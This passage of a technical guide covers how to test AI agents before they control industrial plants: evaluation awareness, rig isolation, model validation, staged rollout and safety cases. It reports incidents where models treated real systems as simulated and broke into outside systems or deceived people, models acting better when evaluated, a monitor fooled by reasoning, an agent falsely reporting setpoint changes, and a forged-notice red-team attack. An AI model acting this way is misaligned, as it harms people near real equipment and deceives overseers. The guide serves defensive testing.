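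### Why the models carried on

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view. It found that the models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

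The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the incident separately, without the history of the run, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly stated in its written reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions that the system was real.

Anthropic also replayed the recorded runs from key moments, changed one piece of evidence, and counted how often the model continued.

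| Model | What Anthropic added | Continued without it | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that it was live on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
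| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A thought, inserted into its reasoning, that the system was real | 94.5% | 0% |

The first row is the most worrying because Mythos 5 acted just as often after the added signs, even though the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. Even after the outright statement, it looked for a simulated substitute in 22 percent of replays. Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, so further proof made no difference, while a ban changed its behaviour.

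In the original run, the internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company's name. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays from that moment, so the good outcome may have been luck.

### Isolation rules for an industrial rig

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company happened to have almost the same name as a real one. An industrial rig resembles the real plant by design. The simulated pump usually has the same label as the real pump, and perhaps the same network address, so a command that escapes from the rig may work on the real pump.

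| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| No network route to live controllers | A command for the simulated pump starts the real one |
| Separate credentials | A password copied from the plant works on real equipment |
| Physical disconnection or a one-way link | A wrong setting or a software flaw opens a path to the plant |
| A stop outside the agent's reach | A run continues for hours after it has gone wrong |
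| An isolation check before every run | A path stays open because nobody has looked |

Testers often build a rig from copies of the plant's configuration files, manuals and logbooks, any of which may contain a working password. They should replace every password in the copies, and live controllers should reject the rig's own accounts, so that an open path to those controllers isn't enough to give the agent control of them.

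Physically disconnecting the rig from the plant's network prevents configuration mistakes that software can't rule out. If the rig needs current plant data, a one-way link can supply it. The link's hardware can carry data in only one direction, for example by having a light source on the plant's side and only a light sensor on the rig's side. Neither measure helps if someone later connects a laptop to both networks.

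An agent whose LLM runs on a supplier's server can't work in a completely disconnected rig. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for outside testers that address this. By default, the only connection out of the test environment should go to the model service, and the service's access keys should stay outside the environment. An owner who wants full disconnection needs a model that runs on local hardware.

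The stop should cut the agent's connection to its tools without relying on the agent's cooperation, and on a hardware-in-the-loop rig it should also cut power to any real equipment. The simplest trigger is any network traffic to an address outside the rig. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning is less dependable. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated, but it flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. For the internal research model, though, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm, so it makes sense to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

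To check isolation, the tester can put a dummy device on the plant's network and confirm before each run that the rig can't reach it. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for ways out of the environment before the main test, under close supervision and without internet access. This may reveal flaws that a routine check would miss.

Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, the agent has to decide what else is false. But instructions don't replace physical barriers. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if the reminder came three turns earlier.

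Impossible tasks are another risk. Three of the four incidents began after the model had failed to reach or defeat its intended target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command to do so didn't work. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to give up, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target dead.

Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution. A plant test can't always follow this rule because some faults have no remedy, which may be true of the four condenser scenarios in OperAItor. In such scenarios, the agent needs a command for calling an operator, and the tester should check that the command works.

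### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its belief that it is. Testers can't observe a belief directly. Anthropic's investigation used four indirect methods, and each has a weakness.

The easiest way to check whether an agent believes it is in a test is to read its written reasoning, but models don't write down everything that affects their actions. Mythos 5 mostly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this as what the model believed. Anthropic later said it should have avoided such strong claims about the model's beliefs.

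Testers can also interrupt a run and question the agent. Its answer depends on the wording, so a general question about what is going on may get a different reply from a direct question about the internet. Opus 4.7 said yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when told that the answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read.

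Interpretability tools look in a model's internal activity for signs that it believes it is in a test. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation, one such tool found a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations. Plant owners usually can't use this method unless their supplier gives them access to the model's internals.

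Changing the evidence and replaying the run is the most useful method for a plant test, because it measures what the agent does. But a replay starts partway through a run, so the model may simply continue a bad course it has already begun.

### How awareness can bias a plant test

An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. Anthropic warns that models may be able to selectively behave better when they know someone is evaluating them. In the tank example, such an agent might verify every reading during the test but skip these checks in service.

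An agent that believes it is in a test may also be more reckless, because nothing seems to be at stake. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people or companies it met for bots or actors. In a plant, a similar agent might accept that a pump is real but treat the mechanic beside it as part of an exercise.

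These percentages don't estimate how often the models would do harm in real use, because the program that ran the scenarios was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right that the environment was simulated. Anthropic suggests that the models may tend to assume a simulation when they are unsure because many of the websites and applications they used in training were imitations. An agent trained mostly on plant simulators could develop the same tendency.

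A short calculation shows how far awareness could distort a result. Let b be the share of runs in which the agent treats the plant as simulated, f₁ its failure rate in those runs and f₂ its failure rate in the others. The overall failure rate is

b × f₁ + (1 − b) × f₂

Suppose b is 90 percent in the test and 10 percent in service.

| Agent | f₁ | f₂ | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in service |
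|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful when tested | 1% | 5% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| More reckless when nothing seems real | 10% | 2% | 9.2% | 2.8% |

The first agent is more dangerous, because the test makes it look three times as reliable as it is. The second will do better in service than in the test if it recognises the real plant. If it mistakes the real plant for a simulation half the time, its failure rate in service rises to 6 percent. More runs won't correct either error, because every run has the same bias.

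### Making the test less obvious

Many details can reveal to an agent that a plant is simulated. The readings may have no noise, and the pumps may have names like "Pump 1". Messages from supposed colleagues may read as though an LLM wrote them, a problem that Anthropic found in its own simulations. If the simulator pauses while the agent thinks, the timestamps stand still for 20 seconds at a time. It is also unusual for something to break within the first minute of an ordinary shift.

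Real plant data removes some of these clues. The tester can take the noise, nuisance alarms and logbook from a recorded shift, let several quiet hours pass, and then use the process model to produce the fault. A change in the noise pattern may still reveal the switch from recording to simulation, and the quiet hours make each run longer and more expensive.

Even perfect realism may not convince the agent. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the computers it reached as proof that someone had staged them, and it distrusted genuine security certificates because it didn't recognise them. A real plant will also show the current date, so an agent could mistake it for a simulation, and that mistake could injure someone.

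It is better to measure the effect of the agent's belief that it is in a test than to rely on preventing that belief. The tester can run the same fault from the same starting condition in three versions: one with only neutral instructions, one that adds a screen labelled "training simulator", and one that adds signs of a working plant, such as the names of the people on shift. The instructions can stay the same in all three versions and in service if they list the equipment the agent may operate and don't mention whether it is real.

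If the agent does worse in the simulator version, the belief matters. If all three versions give the same result, there are at least three explanations: the agent behaves the same way regardless, it didn't notice the labels, or it recognised a test every time. Asking the agent afterwards can help to separate these, though its answers may be unreliable. Some signs would confuse the comparison. For example, a note that a crew is working beside the tank gives the agent a good reason to be cautious whether or not it suspects a test. Detecting small effects takes hundreds of runs of each version, as with any other change to the agent's setup.

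A simulation cannot provide the missing comparison with a run in a real plant, although having the agent propose actions from live data without carrying them out comes close. Until an owner has that evidence, the safest rule is to judge the agent by its worst results. An agent that is safe only when it believes the plant is real has to judge correctly whether it is, and Mythos 5 got that judgement wrong for hours.

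## How far a simulated result carries over to the real plant

An agent that succeeds in simulation can take the same actions in the real plant and fail, because the model is never an exact copy. Suppose the real inflow to the tank is 0.022 cubic metres a second, 10 percent more than the model assumes. The inlet valve jams open when the level is 1.5 m. The agent orders the standby pump to start 20 seconds after the jam, and the pump is running by 70 seconds. In the simulation, the two pumps then remove as much liquid as comes in, and the level stays at 1.85 m. In the real tank, the level is already 1.92 m when the standby pump starts running, and it keeps rising by 1 mm a second. Unless someone acts again, the plant trips eight minutes later.

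### Where the model and the plant differ

A wrong parameter, like this inflow, is only one kind of mismatch.

| Source of mismatch | Example | Effect on the real tank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The inflow is 10 percent higher than in the model | The standby pump slows the rise but doesn't stop it |
| Missing physics | The outlet pump draws in air when the level is low | The outflow drops before the tank is empty |
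| Sensor noise | Waves make the reading jump by 5 cm | The agent reacts to a rise that isn't there |
| Delay | A busy network holds readings back for 30 seconds | The pump order comes too late |
| Wear | The standby pump delivers 80 percent of its rated flow | The level keeps rising after the pump starts |
| Undocumented change | A fitter has installed a larger inlet valve | The tank fills faster than any record suggests |
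| Operators who act differently | Someone opens a drain by hand and doesn't log it | The level falls for no reason the agent can find |

Testers can measure noise and delay in recorded data and add them to the simulation. Wear is harder to simulate because it changes with time, so a model that matched the plant in spring may no longer match it in autumn. Undocumented changes to the plant are harder still, because engineers build the model from records that omit them.

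Varying each uncertain number across its plausible range is better than repeating a scenario with a single estimate, because if the estimate is wrong, every run contains the same error and repetition won't reveal it. If the inflow in the jammed-valve scenario could be anywhere between 0.018 and 0.022 cubic metres a second, we can learn more about the real tank from a few dozen runs spread over that range than from 300 runs at 0.020.

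### Validating a model for one purpose

Engineers validate a model for a particular use by comparing its predictions with measurements from the plant, for the quantities and conditions that matter to that use. A model that is good enough for choosing an energy-saving setpoint may therefore be useless for predicting a trip.

*Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins…* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful example from a plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant keeps a test chamber extremely dry, as battery factories must, by passing the air through a rotating wheel of moisture-absorbing material. The manufacturer doesn't identify the material.

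Joo and colleagues adjusted only four numbers in their model, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any data. They set three of the four from humidity readings at three points in the plant. They then compared the model with measurements they had not used to fit it. The model predicted conditions with the wheel bypassed to within 0.1 °C and the power of the main heater to within 5 percent. It also predicted how the plant responded to sudden changes in its inputs.

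Ordinary operation may not provide enough information to fit a model. When the tank's level is steady, the reading shows only that inflow equals outflow, whether 0.01 or 0.02 cubic metres a second is passing through. If the outlet pump stops, the level rises at 5 mm a second with the smaller flow and 10 mm a second with the larger. Joo and colleagues had the same difficulty with the wheel, because the plant's ordinary operating points fixed only one combination of the wheel's parameters. To fix the rest, they needed the very low humidity at which the recirculating air finally settled. An owner may therefore have to take measurements in unusual but safe conditions, for example during a planned shutdown.

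A model is also validated only over a certain range of conditions. Joo and colleagues considered eight candidate materials for the wheel, and hot air at about 130 °C dries the wheel on each turn. For three of the materials, published measurements stopped at 100, 80 or 60 °C. The simulation would still have run, using the values at the edge of the data, but the software flagged these materials and the researchers left them out of the ranking. A plant simulation needs a similar warning for when the agent takes it outside the validated range, and the tester should record any such run as inconclusive, even if it ends well.

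The safety margin should include the error that remains after validation. Suppose comparisons with the real tank show that the predicted rate of rise can be wrong by 1 mm a second. After three minutes, the predicted level can be off by 18 cm. In a three-minute run, the agent should therefore pass only if the simulated level stays below 2.22 m, which is 18 cm below the trip level of 2.4 m. Errors can also accumulate as air recirculates. In the Korean plant, an error in one component returns to that component's inlet, so Joo and colleagues judged the complete plant as well as its parts.

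A margin covers only the kinds of error that the comparison included. In Xia's simulated grid, the operator's model predicted the highest voltage with a typical error of 0.08 percentage points when the records were correct. A margin based on that figure would be far too small for a feeder whose records list a solar system on the wrong phase. Sensor accuracy also limits the comparison. The Korean plant's humidity sensors can be off by 2 °C in very dry air, so a model that agrees with them perfectly can be wrong by the same amount.

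### Why a training simulator may not be enough

Many plants already have a simulator for training operators, but it may not be suitable for testing an AI agent. For training, the screens must look right, the readings must move in the right direction at roughly the right speed, and the common emergencies must be recognisable. Trainees follow procedures, which keep the simulated plant close to the states its builders planned for. If the simulator behaves unrealistically, the instructor can stop the exercise and explain.

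An agent may run the simulated plant in conditions that trainees avoid. Suppose the training model lets the tank's pumps deliver their full flow until the level reaches zero. Trainees learn never to run the tank that low, so nobody notices the error. To make room for a surge, an agent might run both pumps on a nearly empty tank and get a good score, but the real pumps would draw in air and could be damaged.

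The risk is greatest when the agent learns by trial and error in the same simulator, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including exploiting mistakes in the model. Qi and colleagues note that learning only from recorded plant data avoids the physical danger of experiments, but that the agent may still behave unpredictably if the real setting differs even slightly from the records. More generally, Joo and colleagues state that no model is guaranteed to be accurate in conditions under which the plant has never run.

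Testers can reduce the problem by logging every state the agent visits and asking process engineers to examine the strangest ones. The engineers can then improve the model for those states or use the action gate to keep the agent out of them.

### A gate tested with wrong limits

Rafy measured how much a model error can weaken a safety check. Rafy's action gate, TwinGridShield, calculates what each command would do to a simulated power grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. It blocks commands that would, for example, overload a line, cut off part of the grid or disconnect too many customers.

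A random generator, not an LLM, supplied the commands. In 500 attack trials, it proposed 421 unsafe commands, and the gate released none of them. Rafy states that this proves only that the software follows its own rule. The gate judged each command using the same model and limits that determined whether the command counted as unsafe.

Rafy then made the real grid differ from the gate's model. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate approved.

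| Difference between the grid and the model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real line ratings lower than in the model | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Demand readings wrong by up to this much, in either direction | 2% | 4% | 6% |

A line's rating is the most power it may carry. If the records give 100 MW for a line that can safely carry only 80 MW, a command that raises the flow to 90 MW passes the check and overloads the line. The wrong ratings were all too high. Errors in demand did less harm because some readings were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out.

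The gate rejected no safe commands at any level of error, so an operator would have seen no false alarms to suggest a problem. Using ratings 20 percent below the recorded ones would have caught the overloads, but where the records were right, it would also have blocked safe flows between 80 and 100 percent of the rating.

The percentages apply only to this experiment. Rafy assigned the ratings so that the limits would often matter, tested one command at a time, and used simplified physics that leaves out voltage. The test is easy to repeat on another gate, though, and a claim of zero unsafe releases means little without it.

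### From recorded data to live control

Owners can give an agent authority in stages, each exposing it to more of the real plant. The conditions below are a reasonable minimum.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Reads recorded data and proposes actions | Sound proposals for past incidents it hasn't seen | It misreads real labels, noise or logbooks |
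| Shadow running | Reads live data; its proposals go only to a log | Timely, acceptable proposals through start-ups, shift changes and some real disturbances | Proposals come too late, or the plant departs from the model's predictions |
| Advice | Shows its proposals to operators, who decide | The plant responds to accepted proposals as predicted, and operators catch deliberate errors | Operators approve bad proposals, or the response falls outside the expected error |
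| Narrow limits | Changes a few setpoints within a small range | Steady control, reports that match the log, a fallback that has worked | A trip, an emergency takeover, or a report of something that didn't happen |
| Wider limits | Changes more setpoints, or changes them further | The same record at each new limit | Any of the above, or a change to the plant or the agent |

The best measurement of how well replay predicts behaviour after release comes from chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often each would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates.

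Most forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecast direction was right 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. In the worst case, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

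Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software environments, and much less to changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A plant owner should therefore reproduce the agent's tools closely, including their timeouts and error messages. Williams and colleagues also warn that the method will probably miss very rare failures.

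During shadow running, engineers can test the simulation as well as the agent. They start the simulation from the plant's current state, feed in the operators' real actions, and compare its prediction with what happens in the plant over the next hour.

The advisory stage is the first at which the agent's choices can affect the plant. Operators tend to accept proposals they would have made themselves, so the record from this stage provides the least evidence about the agent's unusual proposals, which should be counted separately.

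For the next stage, the owner should choose limits that keep the plant safe even if both the model and the sensor are wrong. In the tank, the agent might be allowed to move the level setpoint between 1.2 and 1.4 m. If the sensor reads 0.3 m low, the true level can reach 1.7 m, which is still far from the trip. Good control within these limits is little evidence of good control at a setpoint of 2 m, so the owner should widen one limit at a time. Engineers can also use measurements from the new conditions at each step to correct the model before the next one.

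Before the trial starts, owners should write down what would make them go back. After six months of energy savings, people will be inclined to explain a bad result away.

### A full-scale grid for testing

Live stages take place mostly in ordinary conditions, where the model was already most accurate. At a full-scale test site, engineers can cause faults on real equipment.

Idaho National Laboratory has a dedicated test grid that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts, a voltage used on regional transmission lines. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes the laboratory's plan to use it to test AI. The TAIGR programme (Testing for AI Grid Resilience) is voluntary and looks for risks such as plausible but wrong recommendations and attacks that manipulate data. It is modelled on CyTRICS, an existing government programme that tests industrial control systems for security weaknesses. Researchers and industry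 partners also started AMARANTH, a project on the safety and resilience of AI in the grid, after a workshop with utilities, suppliers and regulators. Huffman reports no test results, and TAIGR's working groups still had to develop their procedures.

A grid like this replaces the model's physics, protective relays and communication delays with real ones. Engineers can cause the same fault in the simulation and on the test grid, and the difference between the two outcomes measures the model's error in an emergency. Shadow running could take years to provide that measurement. But the test grid isn't the utility's own, so engineers can't use it to find a line rating that the utility has recorded incorrectly. That type of error did the most damage in Rafy's experiment.

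### Yokogawa's distillation column

A trial in Japan shows nearly the whole sequence for a controller without an LLM. The plant, in Yokkaichi, belonged to the chemical company JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. One of its columns separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Rain or snow can suddenly change the temperature, so conventional automation couldn't manage two of the column's valves, and operators set them by hand.

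Yokogawa (2022) describes how engineers built a simulated plant from design information, in which an AI controller learned by trial and error. They checked the controller against past data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. They then checked it on live data, and experienced operators judged its instructions. While the controller was only giving advice, the operators typed its valve settings into the control system themselves, according to the customer's account in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The controller took over the valves only after these steps, and ran them for 35 days from 17 January 2022. The plant's interlocks stayed in place, and operators could switch the controller off and return to normal control. The project took 18 months.

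During the 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A simulated operator that follows a fixed rule would never have made those calls. If the people on shift don't trust an agent, they may take control away from it even when its actions are correct.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems and 40 percent less steam than under manual control, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller. The announcement says the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, while the customer's account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Both may be true, but if the version changed, the 35 days and most of the following year tested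 different controllers.

The method has since spread. At the Fadhili gas plant, Yokogawa let its agents control the core of the gas-cleaning unit only after they had controlled other parts of it. On 19 November 2026 the company began selling a version of its CENTUM control system that includes AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). The functions are now easier to buy, but each new plant still needs its own model and trial.

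### An LLM agent on a real air-conditioning plant

For LLM agents, the best published comparison of offline and live tests comes from the same Korean plant that Joo and colleagues modelled. In October 2026, *Narrow and Deep* reported 14 live runs. In eight, the agent had to raise the humidity of the air leaving the chamber into a target band, and in the other six it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C.

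Each run allowed the agent to change one setpoint. The agent was given the goal but not told which setpoint it could change or by how much, and had to work this out from refused commands. A safety layer served as the action gate. It checked every command against the permitted setpoint, its range, and limits on how far and how often it could change. It also checked whether a person had recently changed anything. If the command passed, the layer wrote the value to the controller, read it back and logged it.

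The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Eleven of the 15 tried to change the chilled-water temperature, which was reasonable because the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting it together with the setpoint the agent was allowed to use. An agent that knows a plant well may try to control more of its equipment, so the limits have to come from outside the agent.

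The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight humidity runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. Other researchers' daytime experiments had left the chamber unusually warm at the start of the two failed runs, so those runs don't show whether the target was achievable.

In one temperature run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes. In that time it reported five setpoint changes, and for four of them it gave values it said it had read back from the plant. Twice it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved and attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on these reports would have believed that the temperature was being controlled. Agents reported changes they hadn't made in at least four of the 14 runs.

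This was hard to foresee from the offline tests, in which four LLMs had to interpret readings or diagnose past incidents in nine tasks built from the plant's records. The models avoided the most tempting mistake in 60.5 percent of trials, and adding a written description of the plant raised this to 80.2 percent. With that description, GLM-5.2, which later carried out most of the live runs, avoided the mistake in 98 percent of trials.

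GLM-5.2's live reports were much less reliable. Depending on the run, 24 to 68 percent of its factual claims had no support in the data it had at the time. Many of these claims came in replies it wrote without reading any of the plant's data. Yet when it had tools for looking up facts about the plant in the offline tests, it used them in every trial, about 16 times on average. GPT-5.6-sol, which also did some of the humidity runs, read the plant's data every time it replied, and only 4 to 19 percent of its claims lacked support.

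The offline tests couldn't have revealed the invented setpoint changes, because the agents had no setpoints to change. Each trial also ended after 25 minutes at most, too soon to reveal inaction like that in the temperature run, where the agent went more than three hours without acting. The tasks differed too much to compare scores directly, but the offline and live results agreed on one point. GLM-5.2 did about equally well offline whether it received its knowledge of the plant as text or through tools, and live runs with either form reached the target equally often.

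A full simulation with working controls and runs of several hours might have exposed the false reports before the agent touched the plant. The evaluator would have had to compare each report with the command log, because the room temperature can drift into the right band without any action by the agent. In two of the live runs, the researchers added the current readings to every prompt and asked again whenever the agent answered without using a tool. In these two runs, which were also shorter, 31 to 38 percent of claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 percent in similar runs without these measures.

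## From test results to a safety case

By the end of testing, a plant owner may have hundreds of simulated runs, a red-team report and several months of shadow running. None of these results alone can justify letting the agent command live equipment. A safety case uses them as evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Industries including rail, nuclear and oil now use safety cases.

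### The parts of a safety case

The top level of a safety case is a claim, a statement that is either true or false. An argument explains why lower-level claims, and ultimately evidence such as a test report, support it. The context defines the terms in a claim and states where the claim applies. An assumption is a statement used without support.

Engineers often draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols.

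| Part | Symbol | Example from the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | The action gate blocks every inflow setpoint outside the limits |
| Argument | Parallelogram | Consider each limit, and each route by which a command can arrive |
| Evidence | Circle | The report of the gate tests |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The version of the gate software |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | No other computer can change the setpoint |

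Arrows with solid heads lead from each claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context and assumptions. A small hollow diamond under a claim shows that the argument for it is still undeveloped. SCSC points out that drawing an argument in this notation doesn't establish that it is true.

### A safety case for the tank agent

Suppose the tank's PLC holds the inflow at a setpoint, and the owner wants the agent to choose that setpoint. The tank normally takes in and lets out 10 litres a second (0.01 cubic metres), and the agent may choose any inflow from 8 to 12. The top claim could be:

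"Letting the agent vary the inflow setpoint between 8 and 12 litres a second does not make overflow more likely than once in 1,000 years."

The context identifies the tank, the protective system, and the versions of the agent's model, instructions and tools. It also excludes untested conditions, such as cleaning and start-up. Six lower claims support the top claim.

| Claim | Supporting test | Strength | What remains assumed |
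|---|---|---|---|
| The protective system stops the inflow before the tank overflows, whatever the agent does | Timed trials of the real level switch and shut-off valve | Strong | Both work when needed, and nobody has bypassed them |
| The action gate lets through only setpoints from 8 to 12 litres a second | Every possible setpoint, sent to the gate with a real PLC behind it | Strong | No command can reach the PLC by another route |
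| The agent rarely lets the tank reach the trip level when equipment fails | Repeated runs in a simulation that keeps running while the agent thinks | Moderate | The scenarios contain the faults that will occur, in roughly the right proportions |
| The agent rarely lets the tank reach the trip level when someone attacks it | Red-teaming with new attacks | Weak | Real attackers are no better than the red team and use the same channels |
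| The simulation predicts the real level closely enough | Comparison with plant measurements, including shadow running | Moderate, within the measured conditions | The plant hasn't changed since |
| Nobody changes the agent or the plant without a review | Audits, and a trial change that the reviewers ought to catch | Weak until there is a record from service | The supplier announces every update |

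The protective system is the easiest part to test because the agent plays no role in it. If the inlet valve jams wide open while the outlet pump is stopped, 22 litres a second flow in and the level rises at 11 mm a second. It covers the 20 cm between the trip level and the rim in 18 seconds. The shut-off valve has to close within those 18 seconds, and engineers can measure its closing time during a planned shutdown.

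The gate's range check is almost as easy to test. If the gate accepts setpoints in steps of 0.1 litres a second, there are 301 values between 0 and 30, so testers can try them all. The check also needs no telemetry, so false readings can't defeat it. But it doesn't prevent the tank from filling. With 12 litres a second coming in and 10 going out, the level rises 1 mm a second, from 1.3 m to the trip at 2.4 m in about 18 minutes. A gate that also predicted the level could stop this, but it might rely on the same false readings as the agent. The safety case therefore needs claims about how the agent behaves as well.

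Hawkins recommends keeping three kinds of argument apart. A risk argument covers whatever directly causes or prevents the hazard, which here means the protective system, the gate and the agent's conduct. The claim about the simulation belongs in a confidence argument, because a more accurate model gives the reader a reason to trust the fault tests but doesn't itself prevent an overflow. Change control belongs in an operational argument, because much of its evidence appears only after the agent enters service. Hawkins warns that when authors mix the three, readers struggle to find the core argument about risk.

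### Why independent protection asks less of the agent

If the protective system is independent of the agent, the expected number of overflows is

overflows per year = times per year the tank reaches the trip level × probability that the protective system then fails

Suppose the protective system fails on one demand in 100. For overflows to happen no more than once in 1,000 years, the tank can reach the trip level no more than once in ten years. If the agent must respond to four disturbances a year, it can mishandle no more than one in 40. Handling 119 randomly chosen faults without a failure would support that limit at 95 percent confidence.

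Without the protective system, the agent could be allowed to mishandle at most one disturbance in 4,000, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 12,000 runs without a failure. Both figures cover only the agent's response to faults, not needless actions when nothing is wrong.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, makes the second approach harder still. Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build it to that standard. An agent that works through the ordinary controls should face at least the same limit. A safety case that needed the agent to fail dangerously only once in 1,000 years would then be unacceptable, no matter how many test runs the agent completed without failing.

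The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. *Safety Case Development* gives the general argument that a design with two parallel channels is sufficient if the channels fail independently, and that an analysis of common failures has to confirm that they do. For the tank, that analysis should include maintenance work that could disable both the controls and the level switch.

The protective system can also be out of order. In December 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the vapour exploded. The tank's level gauge had stuck, and its separate high-level switch didn't work. When technicians take a tank's level switch out of service, the agent should therefore go back to only giving advice.

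Frequent trips also weaken the argument. If the agent brought the tank to the trip level once a month, the formula would give 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 overflows a year, or one about every eight years. The number of trips a year therefore matters for safety, even though a trip counts as a safe outcome in a single run.

A high-level switch also doesn't protect against several hazards other than overflow. With 8 litres a second coming in and 10 going out, a tank at 1.3 m runs dry in about 22 minutes, which can damage the outlet pump. The agent could send liquid through a pipe that a mechanic has opened. A sudden shut-off could raise the pressure upstream, and liquid of the wrong composition could be dangerous at any level. Each of these hazards needs its own claim and protection.

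### Red-team findings as counter-arguments

A successful attack is evidence against a claim. Suppose the red team forges a maintenance notice stating that the level sensor reads a metre too high. The agent then ignores the rising level and holds the inflow at 12 litres a second until the tank trips. GSN represents the record of that run as a circle with a dashed arrow to the claim about attacks, and a cross through the claim marks it as defeated.

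Hawkins distinguishes this kind of challenge, a rebuttal, from undercutting, which attacks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, a reviewer might discover that the red team tested a copy of the agent that couldn't read the shift logbook. The failed attacks would then no longer support the claim about the real agent, which does read it, but the discovery wouldn't show that the real agent is unsafe.

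The owner can respond to a successful attack in three ways.

| Response | For the forged notice | What the safety case must then contain |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Software outside the model accepts notices only from the maintenance system | A repeat of the attack with variations, and a test that genuine notices still work |
| Limit on use | The agent may no longer read maintenance notices | A test that it can't, and a check that it still copes without them |
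| Accepted risk | The owner accepts that such an attack may cause a trip | The reasons, the name of the person who accepted the risk, and a date for reviewing it |

Testers should check a change with the model that will be in service, since the guardrails in NRT-Bench reduced successful attacks on one model but not on the other. Hawkins also allows the safety case's authors to rebut a challenge by showing that it is invalid. To dismiss an attack that worked in simulation, they should have to show that the real plant lacks something the attack needs, such as the channel through which the notice arrived. A general remark that the simulation is unrealistic isn't enough, because it would cast equal doubt on the runs the agent passed.

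Defeating one claim doesn't automatically defeat those above it. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons. In the example, the forged notice caused a trip but no overflow, so the top claim might survive. But the one-in-100 failure probability applies only if trips and failures of the level switch coincide by chance, and an attacker could wait to cause a trip until technicians have disconnected the switch. The top claim therefore survives only if the agent actually loses its authority when the switch is disconnected, so the red team should try to get around that rule.

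A finished safety case can still contain challenges. According to SCSC, some may remain to show how the authors resolved them, and others may represent doubts the owner has accepted. A safety case with no recorded challenges would be suspicious for an LLM agent, because red teams found ways to manipulate every model they tested in NRT-Bench.

### Changes that reopen the case

A new model, prompt or tool reopens every claim it touches.

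| Change | Claims to reopen |
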